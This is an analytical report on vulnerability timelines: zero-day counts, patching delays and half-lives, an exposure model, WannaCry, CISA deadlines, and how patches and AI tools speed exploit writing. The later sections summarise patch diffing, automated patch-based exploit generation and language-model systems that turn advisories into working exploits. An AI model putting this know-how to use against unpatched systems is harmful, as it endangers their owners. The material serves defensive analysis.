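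Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, a sharp fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defenses are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. The fall may not have lasted into 2026. *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported Chrome's sixth case of the year on September 4, and *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported another on September 9. Chrome alone had at least seven in a little over eight months, compared with at most eight for all browsers in Google's count for 2025.

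SecurityWeek's *Google* reports that Google attributed fewer than half of the 90 zero-days to anyone. Among those, commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits it needs, accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups for the first time. Buyers who cannot find a zero-day themselves can get one from these companies.

The closest figure for 2026 covers all exploited vulnerabilities, including n-days. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and suggests attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyze patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws. If so, most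 of the growth is in attacks that a patch could have stopped.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of zero-days investigators count is roughly the number attackers use multiplied by the share investigators detect. Google's count rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025. Attackers may have used 15% more zero-days, or investigators may have detected a larger share of them, say 46% instead of 40%. Both could also have changed, even in opposite directions.

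Better detection probably explains some of that rise. Mobile operating systems account for 6 of the 12 additional zero-days. Charrier and colleagues say that in 2025 researchers more often recovered all the flaws used in a mobile attack, whereas earlier they had sometimes found only one. Some attacks also used three or more flaws, because phones had become harder to break into. Either change raises the count without more attacks.

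Dates of first exploitation would help to separate the explanations. If investigators are getting better at noticing attacks, the lag between the start of a new attack and its detection should shrink, whereas it need not change if attackers are using more zero-days. The comparison has to allow for attacks that began years ago, because a better search will find more of those too. Researchers could also apply one fixed method to archived data from the same set of computers, as Bilge and Dumitras did, so that changes in investigators' attention would not affect the trend. Exploit prices also provide evidence, because they reflect how hard usable flaws are to find.

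The overlap between two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many zero-days both have missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. Symantec's analysts listed 43 zero-days for 2008 to 2011, and Bilge and Dumitras found 18, of which 7 were already known. If all 7 were on Symantec's list, the estimated total is

43 × 18 / 7 ≈ 110,

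about twice the 54 that the two searches found between them. The formula assumes that the searches were independent and that every zero-day was equally easy to find. Neither is quite true here. The automated method could not see web attacks at all, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while flaws that nobody ever disclosed are missing from both lists. But if researchers repeated the exercise every year with the same two methods, a rising count alongside a steady estimated total would point to better detection.

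## Time to patch: writing a fix and getting it installed

The defenders' delay consists of the time to fix a flaw and the deployment time of the patch. These break down into five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The maker confirms the report, judges how serious it is and assigns someone to it | The maker |
| Writing the fix | Programmers find the cause and change the code | The maker |
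| Testing | Testers check that the change closes the flaw and breaks nothing else | The maker |
| Release | The maker publishes the patch, usually with an advisory | The maker, often by agreement with whoever reported the flaw |
| Installation | Owners find their affected systems, try out the patch and install it | Each owner, unless the software updates itself |

In AI training, a single developer usually controls all five stages, and retraining takes the place of installation. Delays in finding a cause and testing a change may therefore apply to proxy repair more than delays from waiting for thousands of separate owners to act.

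### How long makers take

*Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) examined 131 flaws in five open-source programs. Patches came out an average of 52 days after disclosure, but the averages for individual programs ranged from 9 to 73 days. About 43% of the flaws had a patch within a week, and a third took more than 30 days to patch.

The researchers used the dates of successive patch attempts, which bug reports gave for 21 of the flaws, to divide the time into three stages. They counted the time before the first attempt as triage, from the first attempt to the last as writing, and from the last attempt to its acceptance as testing. In the eight cases where producing a patch took more than a day, writing accounted for 89% of the time. Nine flaws needed two to six attempts. For one flaw in ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, the fifth attempt came 96 days after the first.

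A fix usually takes little code. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 CVEs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found that the median fix added four lines and removed two. They conclude that most of the effort goes into diagnosing a flaw and coordinating its repair across the kernel's many supported versions. This is compatible with the 89% figure, because the time between a first and a last attempt includes working out why the earlier ones failed. The kernel study also gives a median of 1,976 days to fix a flaw, but that is counted from when a programmer introduced the flaw, which may go unnoticed for most of that time.

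*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate, based on a search for CVE numbers in the change histories of about 9,800 open-source projects. The median time to fix was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of remaining open after 150 days. Projects with more than 1,000 contributors took a median of 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 for smaller ones. The study counts from when the CVE is published or first appears in any project's history, so a project that heard of the flaw late looks slow. But it also leaves out fixes that came more than a year after publication, which shortens the median.

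Studies that measure from the report to the developers give a similar range. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier medians of 11 days for JavaScript packages and two months for Python packages. It examines flaws that became public more than a year after the first trace of them in a project's records. In a sample of 94, the median time to patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The most common reasons for delay included late reporting to the US vulnerability database and developers misjudging the flaw's severity. In many of these cases, the fix existed long before users had public notice that they needed to install it.

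While they wait for a patch, users can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the part of the program that contains the flaw. Huang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the flaws they checked had such a workaround in the program's settings, and it often disabled more than the faulty part.

### Survival curves and half-lives

One patch may have to reach millions of machines, and some never get it. Researchers include those machines by using survival analysis, which Ablon and Bogart also used for secret flaws. The survival curve shows the share of systems still unpatched at each point in time.

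Suppose a company has ten servers with the same flaw. It patches four on day 3, two on day 10 and one on day 30, and the other three are still unpatched on day 60. The share still open is 60% after day 3, 40% after day 10 and 30% after day 30. The half-life, which is the time until no more than half remain open, is 10 days. But the median time to patch for the seven patched servers is 3 days, and it would stay at 3 days if the company had another hundred servers that it never patched.

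Some systems also drop out of view before anyone patches them, for example because the owner scraps them. The usual correction, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares that stayed open at each step:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of systems patched at a step, and n is the number still unpatched and under observation just before that step. If the company scraps one unpatched server on day 5, five remain when it patches two on day 10. The estimate after day 10 is then (1 − 4/10) × (1 − 2/5) = 36%.

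### Verizon's and Qualys' figures for 2025

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarizes the main patching results from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, to which Tenable, a security firm, contributed data. Organizations fully remediated 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in CISA's catalog that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and organizations had nearly 50% more KEVs to patch.

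CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) adds that organizations had partially remediated another 58% and left 16% untouched. "Partially" presumably means that an organization had fixed the flaw on only some of its machines. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so they don't cover patching since AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers in 2026.

The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records for Verizon's analysis and published more detail in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026). Each record, called an instance, is one flaw on one machine. For the share of instances still open, time is counted from the day CISA added the flaw to its catalog, and each year runs from November to October.

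| Year ending October | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Instances closed (millions) | 61.1 | 115.9 | 285.1 | 480.2 |
| Still open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Still open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
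| Median from detection to closure, closed instances only | 11 days | 12 days | 9 days | 9 days |

Patching improved for two years after the catalog's first year, then fell back in 2025 to about its 2023 level. After a year, 9% of instances, about 47 million, were still open, and patching had slowed considerably. Between days 7 and 28 of the 2025 curve, the open share was halving about every 22 days. Between days 182 and 364 it fell only from 13.4% to 9.0%, a pace at which halving would take more than ten months. The end of the curve is less reliable than the beginning because Qualys could not observe flaws listed late in the period for a full year.

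Abbasi (2026), who leads threat research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders did not slow down in 2025, because the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. But that median ignores everything still open, like the 3-day median in the server example. Qualys' own counts show some slowing. Of the instances open on the day CISA listed the flaw, about 34% were still open four weeks later in 2024, and about 41% in 2025.

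Much of the early slowing seems to have come before owners had detected the flaw. The share still open a week after CISA listed the flaw rose by 8.1 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but the share still open a week after the flaw was first detected on the owner's network rose by only 1.9 points. Either owners' scanners found the flaws later than before, or CISA listed them sooner.

### Why the medians are 9, 43 and 87 days

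In *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's studied about 9,500 organizations it rates, using data from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Moody's found that the median KEV took 87 days to patch, about ten times as long as in Qualys' data.

The three medians count different things:

- **Qualys, 9 days.** The clock starts when a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine and stops when that machine is fixed. Open instances do not count. Every machine counts separately, so flaws on large numbers of easily updated laptops and desktops weigh heavily.
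- **Verizon, 43 days.** The figure describes how long organizations take to patch a KEV. Since Verizon separates full from partial remediation, the clock probably runs until an organization has fixed every affected machine, in which case the slowest machine sets the time.
- **Moody's, 87 days.** The clock starts when Bitsight first sees the flaw from outside and stops when half of the flaws are no longer visible. Flaws that nobody fixes do count. The data cover only systems that face the internet and only about 35% of KEVs.

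Outside scans miss most ordinary office computers, which owners patch fastest. This probably explains part of the gap between 9 days and 87. Bitsight also cannot tell a patch from a firewall rule that hides the system, so some of the closures counted in the 87-day figure may not be patches.

The 87-day figure was in the news again in October 2026. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as the time since disclosure, but Moody's had published the same number in April as the time since first detection. The October report used data from February, so it does not show how fast organizations were patching in the autumn.

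Different units also explain how Qualys can find 91% of instances closed while Verizon finds only 26% of KEVs fully remediated. Suppose an organization has 14 machines with the same flaw, and each has a 91.1% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 get it is

0.911¹⁴ ≈ 27%.

In practice the chances are not independent, because one neglected department may leave all its machines unpatched. But the calculation shows that even when each machine is very likely to be patched, the chance that all of them are patched can be low.

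### How a backlog builds up

If a flaws arrive each week and a team closes c of them, with a larger than c, the backlog after t weeks is

B(t) = B(0) + (a − c) × t.

A team that can close 100 instances a week keeps up when 90 new ones arrive each week. If 120 arrive, it falls behind by 20 a week and has 1,040 open instances after a year, even though it works as fast as before. If it takes the oldest first, a new instance by then waits more than ten weeks. If it takes the newest first, it closes five out of six within a week and never gets to the rest. The median time to close, which counts only closed instances, then stays short while the backlog grows, much as in Qualys' records.

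For reward proxies too, the median repair time could be short while the backlog grows, so one would also need to count the known flaws that are still unfixed.

Qualys attributes the decline in 2025 to a workload that outgrew the capacity to patch. Its figures support a milder version of this, because patching also increased substantially. Over four years the number of closed instances rose nearly eightfold, about as much as the workload. In 2025 alone the backlog grew because the workload rose by 78% and closures by 68%.

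The number of instances is also a rough measure of work, because one update can close several flaws on thousands of machines, while a single server that runs a hospital's records may need weeks of planning. Part of the eightfold growth comes from wider coverage by Qualys rather than more flaws per organization, though Qualys considers this the smaller part.

### Whether manual patching has a speed limit

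Verizon suggested that these records may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to assess flaws, approve changes and schedule downtime. The best evidence for such a limit is that between 58% and 64% of instances were still open seven days after detection in each of the four years, despite new tools and growing pressure from regulators.

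This would limit how soon teams can install a fix, rather than how many instances they can close. If teams could close only a fixed number of instances a week, the share closed in the first week should have fallen sharply as the workload grew. But a rule that allows changes only on the second weekend of the month delays an update by the same amount whether it goes to ten machines or ten thousand.

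However, four similar percentages do not establish a fixed limit, because they combine very different systems. Qualys reports that the median time to close a flaw on laptops and desktops, where owners often install updates automatically, was typically less than 14 days. Two flaws in network equipment from Cisco and F5 had medians of more than 230 days. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* gives average half-lives of 36 days for Windows systems and 369 days for network appliances. The combined first-week figure therefore depends on the mix of machines and could stay level because changes in different groups cancel out.

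Owners also patch faster when they consider a flaw urgent. Moody's found a median of 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation, 87 for KEVs and 59 for KEVs that criminals had used in ransomware attacks. In Qualys' data, owners closed 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA had listed the flaws. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that manual patching has reached its limit. The evidence better supports the view that the delay has persisted under current practices and that organizations can shorten it by changing them.

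### Federal deadlines

Governments have tried to shorten the delay by setting deadlines. On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a binding order to US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the time limit for each flaw on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of KEVs?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

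The 16 possible combinations of answers determine how long an agency has to patch. According to Tenable, the strictest requirement, to patch within three days and check for signs of a break-in, applies to any KEV that gives an attacker total control, even on a system that outsiders cannot reach. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* also describes flaws that can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade.

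The order replaces two older ones. According to Automox, which sells patching software, those allowed 15 days to fix flaws on internet-facing systems and about two weeks for anything in the KEV catalog. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or other protection already exists.

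There is little evidence that the earlier deadlines shortened patching. Agencies had to report their progress on KEVs, but CISA did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In one case from 2024, federal agencies had seven days to fix a flaw in Cisco equipment that spies had exploited, but Tenable found that the government sector took an average of 116 days. That average may include state, local or foreign governments, which the deadline did not bind, so it does not show how late the federal agencies were.

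Several comparisons suggest that CISA's listing has some effect on patching speed, but each has another plausible explanation. Owners patch KEVs faster than other flaws, and the listing may be one reason, but most of the organizations Moody's studied don't have to follow CISA's deadlines and may be responding to the news that attackers are using a flaw. The share of Qualys instances open after 28 days fell from 44.6% to 27.0% in the catalog's first three years, then rose again in 2025 while the same rules were in force. The first year was also unusual because CISA had just filled the new catalog with old flaws.

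*The AI Vulnerability Arms Race* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that Moody's found a median patching time of 69 days for banks, 18 days less than for all sectors together, and that Moody's credits strict regulation with making banks better protected than most organizations. But large banks also have more money to spend on security than most, and the comparison does not separate the effect of regulation from that of money.

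The new order may allow a better test, because two flaws that differ in only one of the four answers can have different deadlines. If agencies patch the flaw with the shorter deadline sooner, and organizations outside the government patch both equally fast, the deadline is the likely cause. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines, so there are no results yet.

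## Combining the two clocks: how much harm a lost race causes

Comparing the average time to exploit with the average time to patch does not show how many systems attackers can get into. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws after 1 day and the other half after 99 days, and every owner installs each patch on day 40. The average time to exploit is 50 days, ten days longer than the time to patch, yet for half of the flaws every system is still unpatched when attacks begin. The averages can also make the harm look worse than it is. If attacks on a flaw start on day 20, and nine owners in ten patch on day 5 while the tenth patches on day 305, the average time to patch is 35 days. That is 15 days after attacks start, but nine systems in ten were already patched by then.

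In *Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (2009), Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole distributions of dates. They collected about 27,000 flaws disclosed between 1996 and 2008 and looked up when exploit code and patches became available. By the day of disclosure, exploits existed for 78% of the flaws with a known exploit date, and patches existed for 43% of those with a known patch date. Thirty days later, the figures were 94% and 72%. The exploit percentage was higher at every point from 400 days before disclosure to 400 days after it.

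However, the two sets of percentages describe mostly different flaws. The exploit figures cover 9,243 flaws for which the researchers found published exploit code, and the patch figures cover 3,593 flaws in the products of seven large software makers. Only 743 flaws are in both groups. Flaws with public exploit code by disclosure day make up roughly a quarter of all 27,000 flaws. The dates also show only when an attack became possible, and many possible attacks never happen.

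### A simple exposure model

Harm also depends on how intensely attackers target the systems that are still open. A small model can combine this intensity with the timing. Suppose many systems share a flaw. Once a patch is out, owners install it on open systems at a rate m per day, and once attacks begin, attackers compromise open systems at a rate h per day. If h = 0.01, attackers compromise about 1% of the open systems each day. If h = 1, a system left unpatched lasts one day on average.

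If attacks begin on the day of the patch, the share of systems still open after t days is exp(−(h + m)t). Attackers compromise h times that share per day, and adding this up over all days gives

share compromised = h / (h + m).

If attacks begin d days after the patch, owners have already patched some systems, and only exp(−md) of them are still open. The result is then

share compromised = exp(−md) × h / (h + m).

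If attacks begin d days before the patch, only exp(−hd) of the systems are still uncompromised when it comes out. Owners patch m / (h + m) of these in time, which leaves

share compromised = 1 − exp(−hd) × m / (h + m).

A patching half-life of H days corresponds to m = ln 2 / H, which is about 0.016 for 43 days and 0.23 for 3 days. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median time to patch, treated here as a half-life, and the 3-day figure is CISA's strictest deadline. The 7-day head start matches Mandiant's estimate for 2025. The two values of h are invented for illustration.

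| Attacks begin | h = 0.01, 43-day half-life | h = 0.01, 3-day half-life | h = 1, 43-day half-life | h = 1, 3-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch | 42% | 11% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| On patch day | 38% | 4% | 98% | 81% |
| 7 days after the patch | 34% | 0.8% | 88% | 16% |

When attacks are mild, slow patching matters much more than the attackers' head start. With a patching half-life of 43 days, the head start raises the share of systems compromised only from 38% to 42%. Shortening the half-life to 3 days cuts the share to 11%, even with the head start. Faster patching can't bring it below 7%, because attackers compromise that many systems before the patch exists.

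When attacks are intense and begin a week before the patch, almost every system is compromised before its owner can patch it, so patching speed makes no practical difference. This happens whenever h × d is much larger than 1. If attacks begin on patch day, owners need a patching half-life under 17 hours to save half of the systems. If attacks begin a week after the patch, shortening the half-life from 43 days to 3 cuts the share of systems compromised from 88% to 16%. The same change in time to exploit can therefore be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on h and m.

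These figures are illustrations, not estimates of real losses. The model assumes that every system has the same constant h and m, that systems are compromised independently of each other, that patches work, and that attackers continue until every system is patched or compromised. Real patching has a longer tail than a constant rate implies. With a constant 43-day half-life, 0.3% of systems would still be open after a year, whereas Qualys found 9% of instances still open.

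The intensity of attacks also varies widely. For most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found, their figures imply an attack rate below 3 in 10 million computers per day, assuming an attack of average length. The rate among computers that ran the vulnerable software would be higher. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) allows for changes in intensity by treating the attackers interested in each flaw as a population that can grow or die out.

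The model also counts a system as lost regardless of how long the attacker stays in it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats the length of a compromise separately. Its numerical experiments show that faster repair can shorten compromises without making them less likely. Faster repair may therefore reduce harm in some cases where the table shows no benefit.

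### WannaCry

WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers and demanded payment to release them, spread around the world on May 12, 2017. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) states that its makers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, so they did not have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. Microsoft had released a patch on March 14, which gave owners of supported Windows systems 59 days to install it.

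The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, examines WannaCry's effect on England's National Health Service. The service's technology agency, NHS Digital, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking hospital trusts to install the patch. It could not force them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. On May 12 WannaCry infected 34 of the 236 trusts, locking them out of devices, and also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The service estimated that it cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

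Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered. About 5% of the service's computers and equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some of these were built into machines such as MRI scanners that the trusts could not update themselves. Microsoft issued a patch for XP only after the attack. Even without a patch, trusts could have blocked the infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly.

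In the exposure model, a 43-day half-life would leave 39% of systems open after 59 days, and a 3-day half-life would leave about one in 800,000. Faster installation would therefore have prevented nearly all the infections on supported systems, however intense the attack. WannaCry was intense, infecting 14% of the trusts in less than a day even though some of the others had presumably patched. As a daily rate, that is more than ten times the lower value of h in the table.

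WannaCry breaks several of the model's assumptions. It spread automatically from one computer to another, so each infection made others more likely, and organizations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being counted as infected, in some cases because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The share of systems compromised therefore understates the harm. The attack also stopped before it ran out of targets, because a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" that evening, after which WannaCry no longer locked the devices it infected. The National Audit Office concluded that the disruption could otherwise have been worse. The patch had been available for two months, but many trusts had not installed it, so limiting the damage that day depended on the kill-switch.

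### How few flaws attackers use

To see whether exploitation was keeping up with the growing number of CVEs, Garrity divided the number of flaws newly identified as exploited in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that latest half-year, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, but the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The ratio differs somewhat from the share of CVEs that attackers ever exploit, because some of the newly exploited flaws date from earlier years and attackers will exploit some of the new CVEs later.

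Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He takes the similarity to the overall 1.4% as a sign that AI-found flaws are not especially likely to be exploited. But with only 14 cases, a true rate from about 0.7% to 2.2% would fit the data. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. A closer comparison is the share of CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. They exploited roughly 200 that quickly, and Garrity's ratio implies that about 35,000 CVEs came out in that half-year, so the share is about 0.6%. If most of the AI-found flaws are also recent, attackers may have exploited them more often than other flaws of the same age.

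One of several possible reasons for the falling ratio is that attackers have limited time. If a fairly constant number of skilled people were choosing from a growing list of flaws, the count of early exploitations would stay steady, as it has. In that case the increase in new flaws does little harm for now, but AI agents like those in the PaperCut campaign could remove the limit.

Attackers may also leave many flaws alone because exploiting them would not be profitable. A flaw in rarely used software may not be worth the work of exploiting it, and a criminal with one reliable exploit for a popular product has little need of a second. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for them. If the defender spends enough, the attacker's expected return no longer covers the cost of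 searching, so the attacker stops. Repair can therefore prevent attacks even through flaws that nobody has fixed. This protection would weaken if AI made searching cheaper.

Some exploitation goes unseen. Frei and colleagues point out that criminals can use an exploit against a few chosen targets to avoid detection and keep it working for longer. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws it listed as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Other observers supplied the evidence for the rest, and the list would omit any flaw that attackers use only where nobody is watching.

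Evidence of exploitation also often arrives months after disclosure, as in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the major AI programs for finding flaws, run by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, started only in April and May 2026. The delay in evidence is the easiest of these explanations to test. If it is the main explanation, the share of early-2026 flaws known to be exploited should rise to match the share for earlier years by about 2028.

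Finally, the ratio may have fallen because defenders are finding more flaws that attackers would never have found. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company credited AI with the increase. Such flaws raise the count of CVEs but give attackers little if owners install the patches.

If attackers leave most flaws alone because they lack time or expect no profit, the low share of flaws exploited mainly reflects limits that have no obvious equivalent in AI training.

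### When both sides get faster

The exposure model gives a first idea of what happens if AI speeds up both attack and repair, as it may. If attacks begin on patch day, doubling both h and m doesn't change the share compromised, because h / (h + m) stays the same. But with h = 0.01, a 43-day half-life and a 7-day head start for the attackers, doubling both rates raises the share from 42% to 46%. If attacks instead begin 7 days after the patch, doubling lowers the share from 34% to 31%. Equal acceleration thus helps whichever side starts first, as long as the head start stays the same length.

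*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model and reaches a more pessimistic result. It treats a system's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Defenders have limited capacity, so a longer queue slows the work on each flaw while giving attackers more targets. When AI multiplies the rates of discovery, exploitation and patching by the same factor, the number of successful exploits can grow by more than that factor.

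How much a defender gains also depends on which stage becomes faster. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) fitted curves to earlier data on how long it takes to write a patch, install it and write an exploit. They assumed that owners install half of all patches within 100 days. To estimate the share of systems that are exploitable, they multiplied the share without the patch by the chance that an exploit exists. For flaws disclosed before a patch was ready, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

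Lohn and Jackson estimate that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%, while eliminating the time needed to write patches would lower it by only about 13%. If AI could write both patches and exploits instantly, about 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in their baseline, because installation would still be slow. Like the figures from Frei and colleagues, these estimates describe the opportunity for attack. They include no attack rate such as h, so they show how many systems attackers could enter, not how many they do.

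Lohn and Jackson also modeled the search for new flaws. They assumed that discoveries slow down over time according to

R = C × t^(−α),

where R is the number of discoveries per week, C the initial rate, t the time in weeks, and α a measure of how quickly flaws become harder to find. If α is above 1, the search eventually runs dry. With their values for fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, the total levels off at about 43 flaws. If α is below 1, discoveries continue indefinitely. The people who report flaws to companies for rewards have an α of about 0.4, which gives roughly 100 flaws in the first year and 400 in ten. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster searching helps defenders, who can find and fix flaws before release. But tools that go on finding new kinds of flaws may do more harm than good, because they keep supplying attackers with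 new openings after the software is in use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, are more optimistic about the long run. In their model, a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, neither more than N, the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

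A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose N is 10 and both sides search equally well. If each finds 2 flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 0.9 at 9 and zero at 10. More searching by both sides therefore favors the attacker at first and the defender later. Similar tools also favor the defender, because both sides then tend to find the same flaws.

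The result depends on the defender finding most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, ignoring the time needed to write and install a patch. Under that assumption, the flaw behind WannaCry would count as harmless on May 12, 2017, the day the worm used it to spread around the world. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead assumes that defenders have a limited capacity to repair what they find. Faster discovery then adds to the backlog, and as the backlog grows, defenders also get worse at picking out the urgent flaws. A defender could know about nearly every flaw in a system and still leave more of them open than before.

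## Patches that inform attackers or fail to fix

A patch can show attackers where the flaw is, and some patches leave part of the flaw open or break something else. The exposure model instead assumes that patches work and have no effect on when attacks begin.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch fixes a flaw by changing the code that contains it, so anyone with copies of the software from before and after the patch can compare them for clues to the flaw. This is called patch diffing. Suppose a program copies a name into a space with room for 64 characters, and the patched version first checks that the name fits. A reader who notices the new check can infer that the old version accepted longer names and handled them unsafely.

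The comparison is easiest for open-source software, because the project usually publishes each change line by line. For other software, attackers compare the compiled programs, using tools that match up the unchanged parts. A maker can leave a flaw out of its release notes, as SonicWall did, but the change is still in the patch. Fixes are often only a few lines long, which narrows the search.

A patch protects only the systems that have installed it, and attackers can study it as soon as it comes out, so owners need to install it before attackers turn it into an exploit. In the exposure model, if the patching half-life is H days and attackers take w days to build the exploit, the share of systems still unpatched when they finish is 2^(−w/H).

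If unpatched systems have a half-life of 43 days, 70% are still open when an exploit takes 22 days to write, the median that Ablon and Bogart found for skilled exploit writers before AI agents. If the exploit takes four hours, 99.7% are open. With a half-life of 3 days, cutting the writing time from 22 days to four hours raises the open share from 0.6% to 96%. Faster exploit writing therefore increases exposure most for owners who patch quickly, because they used to patch almost all their systems before attacks began.

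### Generating exploits from patches

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a program could do much of the attacker's work. They focused on patches that add a check on the program's input. Their system compared the unpatched and patched versions to find the new check, then worked out which conditions an input must meet to reach that check and fail it. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, produced a candidate input, which the researchers ran on the unpatched version to see whether it caused harm.

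The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update, generally within minutes. The researchers counted any input that made the old version behave unsafely as an exploit, even if it only caused a crash. They chose the five programs as a demonstration, not as a random sample, and acknowledged that the method would not work for every patch. They concluded that when some users receive a patch hours before others, an attacker among the first recipients could attack people who had not yet had a chance to install it. One remedy they suggested was to send everyone the patch in encrypted form and release the key to all of them at once.

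Language models made the approach less dependent on the type of patch. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (August 2025), Weiss and Khayet described a system that gave models the public advisory and patch for a flaw in open-source software. The system wrote an exploit and tested it on both the vulnerable and patched versions to rule out exploits that only seemed to work. It produced more than ten working exploits, each in 10 to 15 minutes and for about a dollar. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah and colleagues (2025) reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77.

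Neither result measures how fast attackers break into real systems. The models worked from written descriptions of the flaws as well as the code, and they attacked undefended test installations. The PaperCut campaign is better evidence of real-world speed because it reached a real victim in under four hours.

### Embargoes and rumors

Open-source projects try to give defenders a head start through an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. A PHP fix, for example, passes from the project to the distributors that package it and then to the companies that host websites. If the distributors and hosting companies all receive the fix before that date, they can have updates ready when the details become public.

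In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that a rumor could be enough to defeat an embargo. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of a flaw that his AI agents found before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The programmer Simon Willison concluded that such fast discovery seemed incompatible with existing embargo practices. This was one case, and Madhavapeddy knows how to direct such a search, so it does not show how often a rumor is enough.

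It does change what counts as a leak. Suppose 100 organizations keep a secret for 30 days, and each has a 0.01% chance per day of letting out the full details. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999^(100 × 30) ≈ 26%.

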